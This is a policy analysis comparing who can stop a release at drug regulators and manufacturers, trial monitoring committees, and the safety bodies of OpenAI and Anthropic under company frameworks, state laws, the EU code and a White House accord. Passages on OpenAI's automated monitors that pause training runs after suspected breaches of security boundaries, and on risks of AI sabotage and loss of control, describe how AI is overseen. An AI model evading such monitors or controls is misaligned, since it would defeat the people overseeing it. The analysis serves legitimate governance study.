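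A vote against a drug often delayed it and, in most cases, kept it off the market for the whole study period. Among drugs that the FDA eventually approved, the median wait was 74 days after a favourable vote and 700 days after an unfavourable one. Companies may have produced new evidence during those two years, so a late approval doesn't necessarily mean that the FDA overrode the committee. The FDA usually didn't call the committees back to judge any new evidence.

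The advisers had less influence when they recommended action on drugs already on the market, such as a new warning or a withdrawal. Zhang and colleagues found that the FDA went against 13 of 27 such votes. Brennan reports that in 12 of those 13, the FDA had not taken the recommended action within a year. Daval and colleagues allowed more time and found that the FDA departed from only 3 of 26 votes, each time doing less than its advisers wanted. The numbers are small, but they fit the idea that it is easier to keep a product off the market than to act against it later.

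High agreement does not prove that the advisers had real authority. Daval and colleagues point out that the FDA may find its advisers persuasive, but the advisers may also be good at predicting what the FDA would do anyway, or the FDA may arrange the committee to get the answer it wants. *Temporary FDA Advisory Committee Members, Recommendations, and Agency Actions, 2017-2021* offers some evidence on this last possibility. About half of the voters at 88 meetings were temporary members. If the FDA had picked them to support its plans, their majority vote should have matched its decisions much more often than the permanent members' did. The temporary members' majority matched 87.5% of the time and the permanent members' 80.7%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

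The FDA can also avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it. Daval and colleagues counted 50 meetings of its drug advisory committees in 2012 and 18 in 2021. They also cite an earlier study in which the share of new drugs that went to a committee before approval fell from over half in 2010 to 6% in 2021. The 88% agreement rate covers only the questions that the FDA chose to put to a vote.

A right to be consulted can be insecure. In 2022 Marty Makary, who later became the FDA's commissioner, complained that the agency had approved covid boosters for children aged 12 to 15 without asking its vaccine committee, calling this "a slap in the face to science", according to KFF Health News' *Under Trump, FDA Seeks To Abandon Expert Reviews of New Drugs*. But in 2025, with Makary in charge, the FDA moved to phase out committee meetings on individual drugs. It held seven that year and went against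 three of the votes, according to a count by the investment bank Jefferies in BioSpace's *FDA Went Against Adcomm Votes More, Held Fewer Meetings in 2025*. The next meeting on a drug was on April 30, 2026, after a gap of nine months.

Makary left in May, and the committees were voting on individual products again that summer. One of them backed Replimune's melanoma treatment by 10 votes to 3. BioSpace's *Chaotic adcomms threaten to derail FDA’s bid to renew trust* reports that the FDA's own deadline for a decision passed without an announcement. Replimune still couldn't sell the treatment, because sales require the FDA's approval.

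### Monitors who see what the sponsor cannot

Patients, doctors and the sponsor of a clinical trial are often not told who is getting the new drug, so that their hopes don't distort the results. The people running the trial might therefore not notice that more patients are dying in one group than in the other. To catch such problems, sponsors of riskier trials appoint a data monitoring committee, a group of outside doctors and statisticians who review the results as they come in. The FDA's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), a draft guidance, explains that the committee recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. It might recommend stopping because the drug is causing unexpected harm, clearly doesn't work, or works so well that there is no need to go on.

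The committee's authority is advisory. The sponsor makes the final decision to stop a trial, as the National Law Review notes in its summary of the draft. But the committee is often the only group that can compare the patients who got the drug with those who did not. In *Antibiotic therapy in viral airway infections (ATHENIAN)*, the protocol for a trial of stopping antibiotics early, the monitors tell the trial's steering committee only whether they recommend continuing, without sharing the results. If the steering committee rejected advice to stop, it would do so without knowing how many patients were at risk. Asking to see the results could make the trial less credible, because people who know the interim results may be tempted to change the trial to suit them.

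A clinical trial's data monitoring committee has no right to decide, but it has the information, unlike a committee with a veto that knows only what management tells it. It probably has considerable real authority as a result, although how often sponsors ignore its advice is hard to count because the advice is usually private. The FDA encourages sponsors to report all of the committee's safety recommendations to the agency, which gives sponsors another reason to take them seriously.

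The arrangement has weak points. The sponsor or its steering committee generally appoints the monitors, though the FDA advises that they should have no continuing financial relationship with a commercial sponsor beyond their pay for this work. The monitors also meet only at intervals while the trial continues. In the antibiotics trial, they review the data after 40, 100 and 200 patients. A short trial can end before they have seen enough data to object. For short trials that need close monitoring, the FDA suggests measures such as a pause before each dose increase. During the pause, the next patients wait for the review, as customers would if a product needed approval before release.

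### Binding on posts, advisory on policy

Meta's Oversight Board has both kinds of authority. Its rulings on individual posts are binding, but when it recommends that Meta change the rule behind a decision, Meta may refuse. So if a badly written rule leads Meta to take down thousands of harmless posts, the board can order Meta to restore the one it reviewed, but the rule stays in force until Meta decides to change it.

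The board's advice could therefore matter more than its rulings, depending on how often Meta accepts that advice. A company could divide authority over its products in the same way, letting a safety board veto the release of a particular model while management set the test limits that determine whether a model counts as dangerous. In the invented case, the board could refuse the launch on Tuesday, and management could raise the limit from 1 in 100 to 10 in 100 by Thursday.

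## What powers do the safety bodies of leading AI companies have on paper?

Whether a chief executive could change a safety limit within two days depends on who may amend the company's safety framework. OpenAI's chief executive may amend it after hearing the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, while at Anthropic the directors must approve the change. The two companies' rules are similar in most other respects. Executives decide on releases, and people who might object are mostly heard beforehand or briefed afterwards. There are a few exceptions, and the strongest one at OpenAI rests on a document that the company has not published.

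### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

The group only advises on launches, because OpenAI's 2025 framework leaves "all final decisions" to the chief executive or a delegate. It does decide a few smaller matters itself, such as whether the framework applies to a new model or feature when that is unclear.

That matters because AI companies release many updates between major models. The framework covers every frontier model (one among the most capable) that OpenAI plans to offer customers. It also covers big changes in how people can use an existing model, such as publishing its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. A smaller update, or a compact model trained to imitate a larger one, normally doesn't need a new review unless its abilities have jumped unexpectedly. The group can reject a product manager's claim that a new version is only a minor update.

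The group also approves the company's threat models, which describe how a given ability could lead to mass harm, and judges whether a model has reached the High or Critical level. OpenAI has promised not to launch a High model without adequate safeguards. To launch anyway, the chief executive would have to declare the safeguards adequate, against the group's view if necessary. The group's chair, whom the chief executive appoints, makes any final decision within the group.

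Asking for more tests is probably the group's best way to delay a launch it opposes, since a laboratory study can take longer than the schedule allows. But the chief executive can decide at any point without waiting for the group.

The Safety and Security Committee, which ranks above the chief executive, can review decisions and demand reports, and the board "may reverse a decision" or order a different course. Not For Private Gain points out that the framework predates the restructuring that gave the company and the Foundation separate boards, so it is unclear which of them may reverse a launch. Either could probably do it in practice, since the company's directors oversee its management and the Foundation can replace those directors. It matters more when the directors learn of a launch, because afterward they can have OpenAI switch off a model that runs on its own computers but can't recall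 published weights.

### What the attorneys general secured

In October 2025, OpenAI's safety committee gained the power to require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting the release of a model. This was one of the 20 concessions that Not For Private Gain counts in OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The committee's remit covers the safety practices of OpenAI and the affiliates it controls, in both developing and releasing models. The 2025 framework had promised the committee only "visibility into processes" and the right to review decisions, and OpenAI has not updated the framework to mention the new power.

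A power to halt releases is weaker than a required approval, because a launch goes ahead unless the members act in time. Not For Private Gain refers to a right to approve the company's safety and security actions, but also says the committee "supposedly" has one. The Foundation's board set out the committee's authority in a written consent that OpenAI has not released, despite the campaign's request. For now, outsiders can be fairly confident that the committee has the power to stop a release, and its chair has testified that it twice formally asked for a delay. But outsiders can't be sure that a risky release needs the committee's consent.

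The agreements require directors to consider only OpenAI's mission when they decide safety and security issues, so a director who wants to hold back a lucrative model doesn't have to show that the delay will pay for itself. The rule doesn't help if the company treats a decision as purely commercial. Not For Private Gain asks, for example, whether the committee reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which could be a safety matter, a business matter or both.

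These powers might not last if OpenAI sells shares to the public, which it reportedly plans to do in 2027 or sooner. The campaign wants OpenAI to confirm that the sale won't end the committee's contractual rights or eliminate the special stock that lets the Foundation appoint and remove the company's directors.

### OpenAI's second framework

In May 2026 OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to satisfy Californian and European rules. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

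Besides leaving out most internal use, the new framework is narrower in ways that affect safety staff. It does not require OpenAI to halt development when a model reaches the Critical level, and it makes outside testing optional. The Safety Advisory Group still gives recommendations and may propose changes to the framework, but it no longer decides whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. If too much risk remains, OpenAI promises not to deploy the model until it has added enough protection. The new document refers readers to an appendix of the older framework for details of who makes that judgement, and that appendix gives the chief executive the final decision.

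The new framework is broader in other ways. It covers a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, a far lower threshold than the older framework's definition of severe harm. It also adds harmful manipulation and loss of control to the list of risks.

Not For Private Gain calls the new document "watered-down." OpenAI risks penalties under California law if it breaks that document, so the campaign doubts how committed the company is to rules that appear only in the older framework, including most of the Safety Advisory Group's formal duties. OpenAI says the two documents together describe what it does. That may be true today, but the company can more easily drop a promise that it made only in a voluntary document.

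OpenAI's legal department runs the process for amending the new framework. The company presents material changes to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", not approval, and to the directors of its Irish subsidiary, which is responsible for its models in the European Union. OpenAI promises to publish material changes, and its reasons for them, within 30 days.

### A framework that OpenAI has outgrown

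When OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, none of its models had reached the Critical level, and the company expected to update the framework before any did. The framework's examples of suitable safeguards are for models at the High level. GPT-6 Astra later reached Critical, and OpenAI judged that the model's safeguards met the existing framework. OpenAI described those safeguards in a post two days before the launch.

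Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI was improvising measures it should have written down in advance. The company had delayed parts of Astra's development to build the safeguards, so the framework did have some effect. But the Safety Advisory Group had no published Critical standard to measure those safeguards against. Advisers have a stronger position when they can point to a rule the company has broken than when they can only argue that the protections feel inadequate, especially a few days before launch.

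OpenAI has acknowledged that its safety framework needs work. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) called for an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that a rewrite was under way. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The company was still working on a framework to codify this.

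OpenAI appears not to have published a revised Preparedness Framework by early December, but it has changed its practice. In a November blog post, it wrote that a model must pass a safety review to move from research to internal use and then to release. Decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group, and the directors' committee oversees them. Under the 2025 framework, the group's job includes reviewing each covered launch, so "may" could mean that its role has shrunk, or it could just be loose wording. The revised framework should make this clear.

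### Pausing a training run

In August, OpenAI gave its staff an unusually firm rule for stopping internal work. The company runs automated monitors on training and testing in which powerful models use tools, for example to run code. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

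When in doubt, the teams therefore stop, whereas before a launch the chief executive can decide either way. The teams don't need to convene a committee or persuade an executive first. This rule probably comes closest, of OpenAI's published rules, to letting safety staff stop something on their own authority. But it applies to experiments that seem to be going wrong, not to products that seem too dangerous to sell, and OpenAI did not specify who decides when the work may resume.

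OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. The company was evidently willing to accept that expense, but it will have a constant financial reason to narrow the rule.

### Anthropic's two signatures

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on July 8, sets out a process built around Risk Reports, which assess the dangers of the company's models and explain why it thinks the benefits justify them. Company experts assess the risks and draft the report. Other employees then look for weak methods and missing evidence, and outside experts usually comment too. The report and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy. Those two make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development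 or release plans that depend on it.

The officer's duties include approving relevant development and release decisions, checking major contracts against the policy, and interpreting the policy where it is ambiguous. If both signatures are necessary, the officer can block a release by refusing to sign, a veto that OpenAI's framework gives to no one on its safety staff. But Anthropic doesn't specify in the policy what happens if the two disagree, who appoints the officer, or who can remove them. A chief executive who could replace the officer could get around a refusal, though not without others noticing.

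Objections from other employees have a better chance of reaching the directors than at many companies. After approving a report, the chief executive and the officer must promptly send it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with their decisions and the internal comments. If an engineer writes that the virus tests were too easy, the directors should receive that comment, but only after the executives have decided.

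Until July, all Anthropic staff with regular clearance received the reports without redactions. The company now promises the unredacted version to at least 200 employees and a lightly redacted one to the rest. It explained that some information is too sensitive to share widely in a growing company. That is reasonable, but it means fewer people can check the details.

Employees can also report, anonymously if they wish, that the company has broken the policy. They may go to the officer or to another executive who does not report to the officer, and they must be able to go to a director if the complaint is about the officer. The board receives quarterly updates on all such reports, including those the company found unsubstantiated. The process helps employees who discover that someone skipped a step more than those who think the company followed every step and still reached a dangerous decision,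 because such a decision doesn't breach the policy.

### When the board and the trust must agree

Anthropic's board and trust must both approve a Risk Report if a marginal risk analysis, a comparison with other companies' models, "plays a major role" in the decision to go ahead. The chief executive and the officer cannot proceed if either refuses. This is the clearest approval requirement in either company's framework.

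Anthropic needs approval only if a marginal risk analysis plays a major role in its decision to go ahead, but a related duty has a lower threshold. If the company judges that AI is creating a high level of risk across the industry, and it justifies going ahead even "partly" by such an analysis, it must add a comparison with its competitors to the report. Executives could therefore compare Anthropic with its rivals at length, conclude that the comparison was secondary, and make the decision themselves. The policy does not name anyone else to judge how large a role the comparison played, although directors and trustees who read the report afterwards could object.

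The approval requirement also applies to the Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, rather than to each model. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the policy doesn't clearly require the board and the trust to approve the analysis. So if they approved a report in March, the company might not have to ask them again before releasing a stronger model in May on the same argument about competitors.

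The policy also requires reports to cover models used only inside the company if they pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or runaway AI research than the models in earlier reports. At a minimum, that includes any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale research without human involvement. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that it has such a model, and the next report must review the decision to start using it. Staff could therefore use the model for several weeks before anyone outside learned of the risk.

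Anthropic's board also has to approve changes to the policy, which the chief executive and the officer propose. The board must consult the trust but doesn't need its consent. Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026 and had amended it four more times by July. One of the July changes revised the definition of a "highly capable" model, which determines when several of the policy's stricter rules apply.

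A model is highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. In July, Anthropic specified that the pace itself must speed up. If AI only keeps progress steady when it would otherwise have halved, the model doesn't qualify. Anthropic argues that the threshold should capture the start of a runaway acceleration. That reading is sensible, but the stricter rules could start to apply later than some readers of the earlier text would have expected.

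### Outside reviewers

Anthropic's trust can't block an ordinary release, but it can question the reasoning behind one by requesting an outside review. The company must then arrange the review, which may cover all or part of a Risk Report and may be private. Even without a request, it must arrange a review if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a reasonable safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The company decides whether a model is highly capable, while the chief executive, the officer, the board or the trust can each decide that a report leaves out such information.

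The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and nobody involved may have a close personal relationship with anyone who works there. Reviewers also should not come from organisations whose survival depends on Anthropic and similar companies. They can read everything in the report except what the company must withhold for legal reasons. They may publish criticism of the report, and of how Anthropic treated them, as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

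The review usually comes too late to affect the decision it examines. If the chief executive and the officer approve a report on October 1 and send it to the board and the trust that day, the reviewers must receive it by October 8. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days, which could mean November 7, when customers might already have been using the model for five weeks. Anthropic says it will try to move towards finishing the review before the board and the trust consider the report. When the trust has to approve a report, it could presumably wait for the reviewers anyway.

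About once a year, a separate outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, not whether its decisions were right. Such checks can find lapses. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk.

### When a rival takes more risk

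Both companies have written down what they may do if a competitor is less careful. The argument for such clauses is that one company's caution may achieve little, because an attacker refused by OpenAI's model can turn to a rival's if it already helps people build weapons. Anthropic adds that if careful developers pause while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful ones will no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic wrote in its policy that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

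To lower its safeguards, OpenAI must announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and not meaningfully raise the overall risk. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) also sets some smaller conditions. OpenAI promises to first "rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has actually changed". It must also share information showing that its safeguards are still stronger than the rival's, and it may adjust them only in the area of risk concerned, such as hacking.

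The requirement to stay more protective than the competitor prevents a complete race to the bottom, but it still leaves room to weaken safeguards. If one company's filter let through 20% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's let through 1%, OpenAI could relax its filter to let through 15% and still be more protective. If other developers adopted the same clause, they could all end up only slightly more protective than the worst company.

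The condition about overall risk is meant to prevent this, but each company can honestly conclude that its own change adds little to the existing danger. Several such changes together might add a lot, particularly if the careful companies have more users or more capable models than the careless one.

Competitors can also influence OpenAI's decisions without this clause. OpenAI has its Safety Advisory Group consider the risk from other developers' models when judging whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. A rival's careless release can therefore make the same safeguards look more adequate, without OpenAI announcing that it has lowered its requirements.

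Anthropic used to promise that it would reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever others did. In the February rewrite, it replaced that promise with commitments that depend on its competitors. Most of these commitments concern highly capable models. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This commitment lapses once Anthropic no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as safe as they are. If a competitor introduces a much better protection that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but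 won't necessarily delay anything.

These promises do not cover what is perhaps the most likely case. Suppose Anthropic and a rival with poor safety measures are both a few months away from a highly capable model. No commitment to delay applies, because Anthropic has no clear lead and not every competitor is careful. The company writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases its commitments do not cover. The evidence requirements narrow the promises further, because AI companies keep their unreleased models secret. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in.

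The required approval matters most in that gap. If Anthropic decided to press on because a careless rival was close behind, the decision would probably rest heavily on comparison with that rival and so need the consent of both its board and the trust. This involves more people than at OpenAI, where the chief executive decides when to lower safeguards, but Anthropic sets no limit relative to a rival on how far its safeguards may fall, as OpenAI does. Anthropic also promises to maintain or improve its current protections against helping people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, whatever its competitors do.

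OpenAI's Charter also commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shares its values and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Not For Private Gain reports that the agreements with the attorneys general require OpenAI to adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission. The campaign wants OpenAI to confirm that it still intends to keep this promise and to explain how. Neither of OpenAI's frameworks makes anyone responsible for deciding when the promise applies.

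### The rules side by side

The table covers only OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI also have safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Governance is only one of its four headings, alongside risk identification, analysis and treatment, so a good overall score doesn't show that safety staff can stop a release. OpenAI and Anthropic differ even on who may amend the rules, so their arrangements are a poor guide to what the other four companies allow.

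| Body | Who appoints it | What it can do | Who can override it | Does its authority cover internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive or a delegate | Recommends for or against launches; decides doubtful cases of whether the framework applies | The chief executive or a delegate | In particular cases, such as internal agents well beyond existing ability |
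| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | The OpenAI Foundation's board | Demands reports; can require safety measures or halt a release | Unclear, because OpenAI has not released the document that sets out its authority | It oversees model development, but its power to halt internal use is unclear |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer | Not specified in the policy | Approves risk assessments and release plans with the chief executive; interprets the policy | Not specified if the two disagree; the board oversees both | Yes, though Anthropic may publish its analysis weeks after use begins |
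| Anthropic's board | The trust fills four of the seven seats and stockholders fill the rest | Approves changes to the policy; must approve Risk Reports that rely heavily on comparison with rivals | Nobody under the policy, but the trust can remove directors | Only models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The existing trustees | Must approve the same Risk Reports as the board; can require an outside review and must approve the reviewers | A large enough supermajority of stockholders can change its powers | Only models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones |

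## Does any law give safety staff the power to stop a release?

Drug law in the European Union and the United States requires a particular person or department to approve each batch of medicine before the manufacturer can sell it, and the manufacturer can't remove that requirement by rewriting its policy. At AI companies, most of safety bodies' powers come from documents that the companies wrote and can amend. OpenAI's safety committee can halt a release, but that power comes from agreements with two attorneys general, not from a statute that also applies to its competitors.

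### The Qualified Person

Under the European Union's *Directive 2001/83/EC* (2001), a drug manufacturer can't get the licence it needs without the services of at least one "qualified person". The qualified person must make sure that the company has made and checked each batch in line with the law and the terms of the drug's approval. Imported batches usually need a full set of tests again inside the EU. The qualified person then certifies the batch in a register.

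Under the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015), which gives guidance on these rules, an uncertified batch stays at the factory or travels under quarantine to another approved site. The manufacturer needs safeguards, such as separate storage and labelling, to keep it out of the stock that is ready for sale. The batch doesn't ship unless the Qualified Person certifies it, whereas OpenAI's model ships unless the directors act to stop it.

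The directive makes the Qualified Person's duty personal, and working for the manufacturer doesn't reduce it. Otherwise the power would mean little, because a boss could simply order a signature. Each country must enforce the duty through administrative measures or a professional code of conduct, and may suspend a Qualified Person as soon as disciplinary proceedings begin. A Qualified Person who approves a doubtful batch for a sales director therefore risks their career, which gives them a strong reason to refuse and lets them do so without seeming disloyal.

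The company also can't appoint whoever is most likely to approve a release. A Qualified Person normally needs a university degree of at least four years in a subject such as pharmacy or chemistry, plus two years' experience of testing medicines at a licensed manufacturer. Pharmaceutical Technology's *The Role of the Qualified Person in European Pharmaceutical Regulations* adds that the national regulator must register or approve the person. If the company replaces its Qualified Person unexpectedly, it must tell the regulator immediately, and the regulator would probably ask about any batch awaiting a signature. Inspectors can enter the premises at any time, and the register must stay available to them for at least five years.

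The law has some gaps. A licence holder with the right qualifications may act as the Qualified Person, so the owner of a small firm can approve a sale they want to make. The directive doesn't expressly forbid a company with several Qualified Persons from asking a second to certify what the first refused, although the second would take on the same personal duty. Annex 16 also lets Qualified Persons delegate many of the checks, so in practice they rely heavily on other people's records and audits.

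The bigger limitation is that a Qualified Person judges whether a batch matches what regulators approved, not whether the drug should be on the market. If regulators underestimated a drug's risk to the heart, the Qualified Person has no obvious ground for rejecting a properly made batch. The Qualified Person also has little discretion over faulty batches. After an unexpected departure from the approved process, Annex 16 allows certification only if the medicine still meets its registered specifications and an assessment concludes that the effect is negligible.

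A company can accept a veto like this because both sides can usually predict when the Qualified Person will use it. AI safety staff seldom have an outside standard that would make their decisions as predictable. They have to judge whether a model is safe enough, often against limits their own company chose, so a legal veto would give them much more discretion than a Qualified Person has.

The EU is replacing the directive but keeping the Qualified Person role. The European Parliament gave final approval to new medicines rules on November 25, 2026, as Euronews' *European Parliament approves new EU medicines rules. What happens next?* (2026) reported. A compromise text from the Council of the European Union (2026) retains the Qualified Person's duty to certify every batch. It also requires the Qualified Person to visit and regularly audit any smaller sites where a manufacturer makes medicine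 away from its main one. Many of the new provisions will apply only 24 months after publication, according to Sidley's *EU Pharma Package* (2026).

### The American quality control unit

US drug regulations give a manufacturer's quality control unit the power to stop a release. Section 211.22, *Responsibilities of quality control unit* (eCFR), requires every manufacturer to have a unit with the "responsibility and authority to approve or reject" drug products and their ingredients, containers and labels. The unit must have adequate laboratories, and it reviews production records to check that the company has fully investigated any errors. It also approves or rejects products that another company makes under contract, so a manufacturer can't avoid the check by outsourcing.

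The section doesn't require anyone to hold a particular degree or to sign personally for each batch, so the American version probably depends more on inspections. In one inspection finding published by FDAnews, a company's written procedures didn't mention the quality control unit's authority to approve and reject batches. Someone outside the unit had approved the manufacturing and quality records for a batch of lidocaine cream and then released it. The finding didn't concern whether anything was wrong with the cream. US law treats a drug as adulterated if its manufacturer breaks the manufacturing rules, even when the drug itself is fine, and selling an adulterated drug is an offence. An executive who overrules the quality control unit therefore exposes the company to legal trouble whether or not anyone gets hurt.

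### What American states require of AI companies

No American state law gives AI safety staff comparable authority. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most advanced AI models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes the three as very similar, except that Illinois requires audits.

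Their main duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it. These companies must also publish a transparency report on each new model and tell state officials about their risk assessments and any critical safety incidents.

None of the three laws requires a company to let its safety staff veto a release. SB 53 comes closest. It requires the framework to describe the company's internal governance and how the company reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. A chief executive could consider a worrying assessment, release the model anyway, and still comply. In Illinois, the framework must also cover internal governance and the risks of internal use, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), but the summary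 doesn't mention anyone who must approve a release.

State officials don't get a chance to object before launch either. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the Illinois law says a company may publish its transparency report when it deploys the model. A drug company, by contrast, must wait for FDA approval.

Lawmakers chose this light approach deliberately, at least in California. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes it as starting with "structured transparency" and gathering evidence for later regulation without freezing a valuable technology. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Even that bill would not have given a company's safety staff a vote on releases.

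The laws do make it riskier to break a promise. If a company's framework says that no dangerous model will launch without the signature of the head of safety, a launch without it would breach the framework, and the state's attorney general could seek a penalty. But the company doesn't have to make the promise, and it can withdraw it later. Skadden notes that in Illinois a company must publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days. Management could apparently delete the signature rule, launch the model the next day and publish the change weeks later.

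A company that makes strict commitments risks penalties that a company with vaguer commitments avoids. This gives companies a reason to put firm promises in a voluntary document, which is where OpenAI sets out most of its Safety Advisory Group's duties.

Illinois also requires outside audits. From January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later, the company must hire an independent auditor every year to examine whether it complied with the law's framework requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law has detailed rules on the auditor's competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of the findings. An auditor could discover that the head of safety never signed off on a release, but only if the framework requires that signature, and perhaps months after the launch.

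### Europe's code of practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, the act's term for large-scale dangers. Companies can show that they comply by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which independent experts drafted for the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but Meta refused.

The code's chapter on safety and security goes further than the state laws because it sets a condition on release. Signatories agree not to continue developing a model, put it on the market or use it unless they judge its systemic risks acceptable. If they judge the risks unacceptable, they must take steps such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or keeping it off the market. But the company itself decides whether the risks are acceptable.

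Under the chapter, signatories also assign the oversight of risk to, for example, a committee of directors or an independent council. A senior executive who doesn't also run research or product development supports and monitors risk management, and internal or external auditors check it. All these people should have enough staff, money, information and computing power, and employees should feel able to challenge decisions about risk.

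A company that did all of this would satisfy several of the tests of independence that apply to safety boards, but it would still not have to give any of these people a veto. The European Commission has more power, since the AI Act lets it require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But as a regulator, it may know much less about an unreleased model than the engineers who tested it.

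### What overruled staff can do

A Qualified Person who objects to a release can refuse to sign off on it. If an executive rejects an AI safety engineer's objection, the engineer has to persuade someone else to act, and the main legal help available is whistleblower protection.

California's SB 53 protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company that it has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk. They need only reasonable cause to believe what they report.

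In the invented case of the virus filter, the engineer can report a clear violation if the company's framework contains the limit that the filter failed to meet. If management raised the limit before the launch, the engineer has no broken rule to report and must argue that the launch itself is dangerous enough. That is harder, because the engineer has just lost the same argument inside the company.

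Employees in California who suffer retaliation can seek a court order against their employer and recover their lawyers' fees, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The order would address the retaliation and wouldn't stop the product's release. Only the attorney general can seek civil penalties for breaches of SB 53's other rules, and by then the model may have been on sale for weeks.

In Illinois, large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting process, send monthly updates to employees who file reports, and give officers and directors a quarterly summary of the reports. Employees can also use the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. The firm found no whistleblower provisions in New York's RAISE Act, so engineers there must rely on the state's general employment law.

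Whistleblower protections may have their greatest effect before anyone uses them. An executive who knows that an engineer can lawfully report a test result to the attorney general has a reason to take the result seriously, or at least to write down a good answer to it. But this effect depends on employees being willing to risk their careers, and on executives believing that they would.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes that Congress create a board of technical experts if the United States pursues artificial general intelligence through a single centralised project. The board would have the legal authority to approve or reject key decisions, such as training a new model or giving it more access to other systems. Technical staff as well as leaders could trigger an emergency pause. Because the proposal is for one project under close government control, it would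 need changes to work for several competing companies.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The US government has so far preferred voluntary commitments. In June 2026, President Donald Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). On September 29, he and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's term for AI. The law firm saw the accord as a shift towards what Trump called "self-policing".

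The Accord asks each company for four layers of control. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses it. An independent committee of the company's directors receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the auditors.

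The Accord does not give any of its four layers the power to stop a release. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the wording for each. The company will "empower" its internal team to ensure that the controls operate as intended and that any issues "are remediated", and the directors' committee has a similar duty to see that problems get fixed. The committee could argue that this duty requires it to hold a launch until a problem is fixed. But the Accord sets no deadline for repairs, so a company could launch first and fix the problem later. The outside auditor only assesses the controls.

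The Accord isn't legally binding, although Trump called it "morally binding". It has no penalties, supervising agency or certification process, according to National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord*. It also doesn't name a common auditor or specify a single testing method, according to Kumari's *US AI accord*, so two companies could both pass their audits without meeting the same standard.

On December 3 the White House added deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for internal controls by December 31, 2026. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have a committee of directors meet by then to review compliance. Outsiders will at least be able to see whether a company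 has hired an auditor on time. The committee deadline changes little for OpenAI and Anthropic, whose boards already had safety committees.

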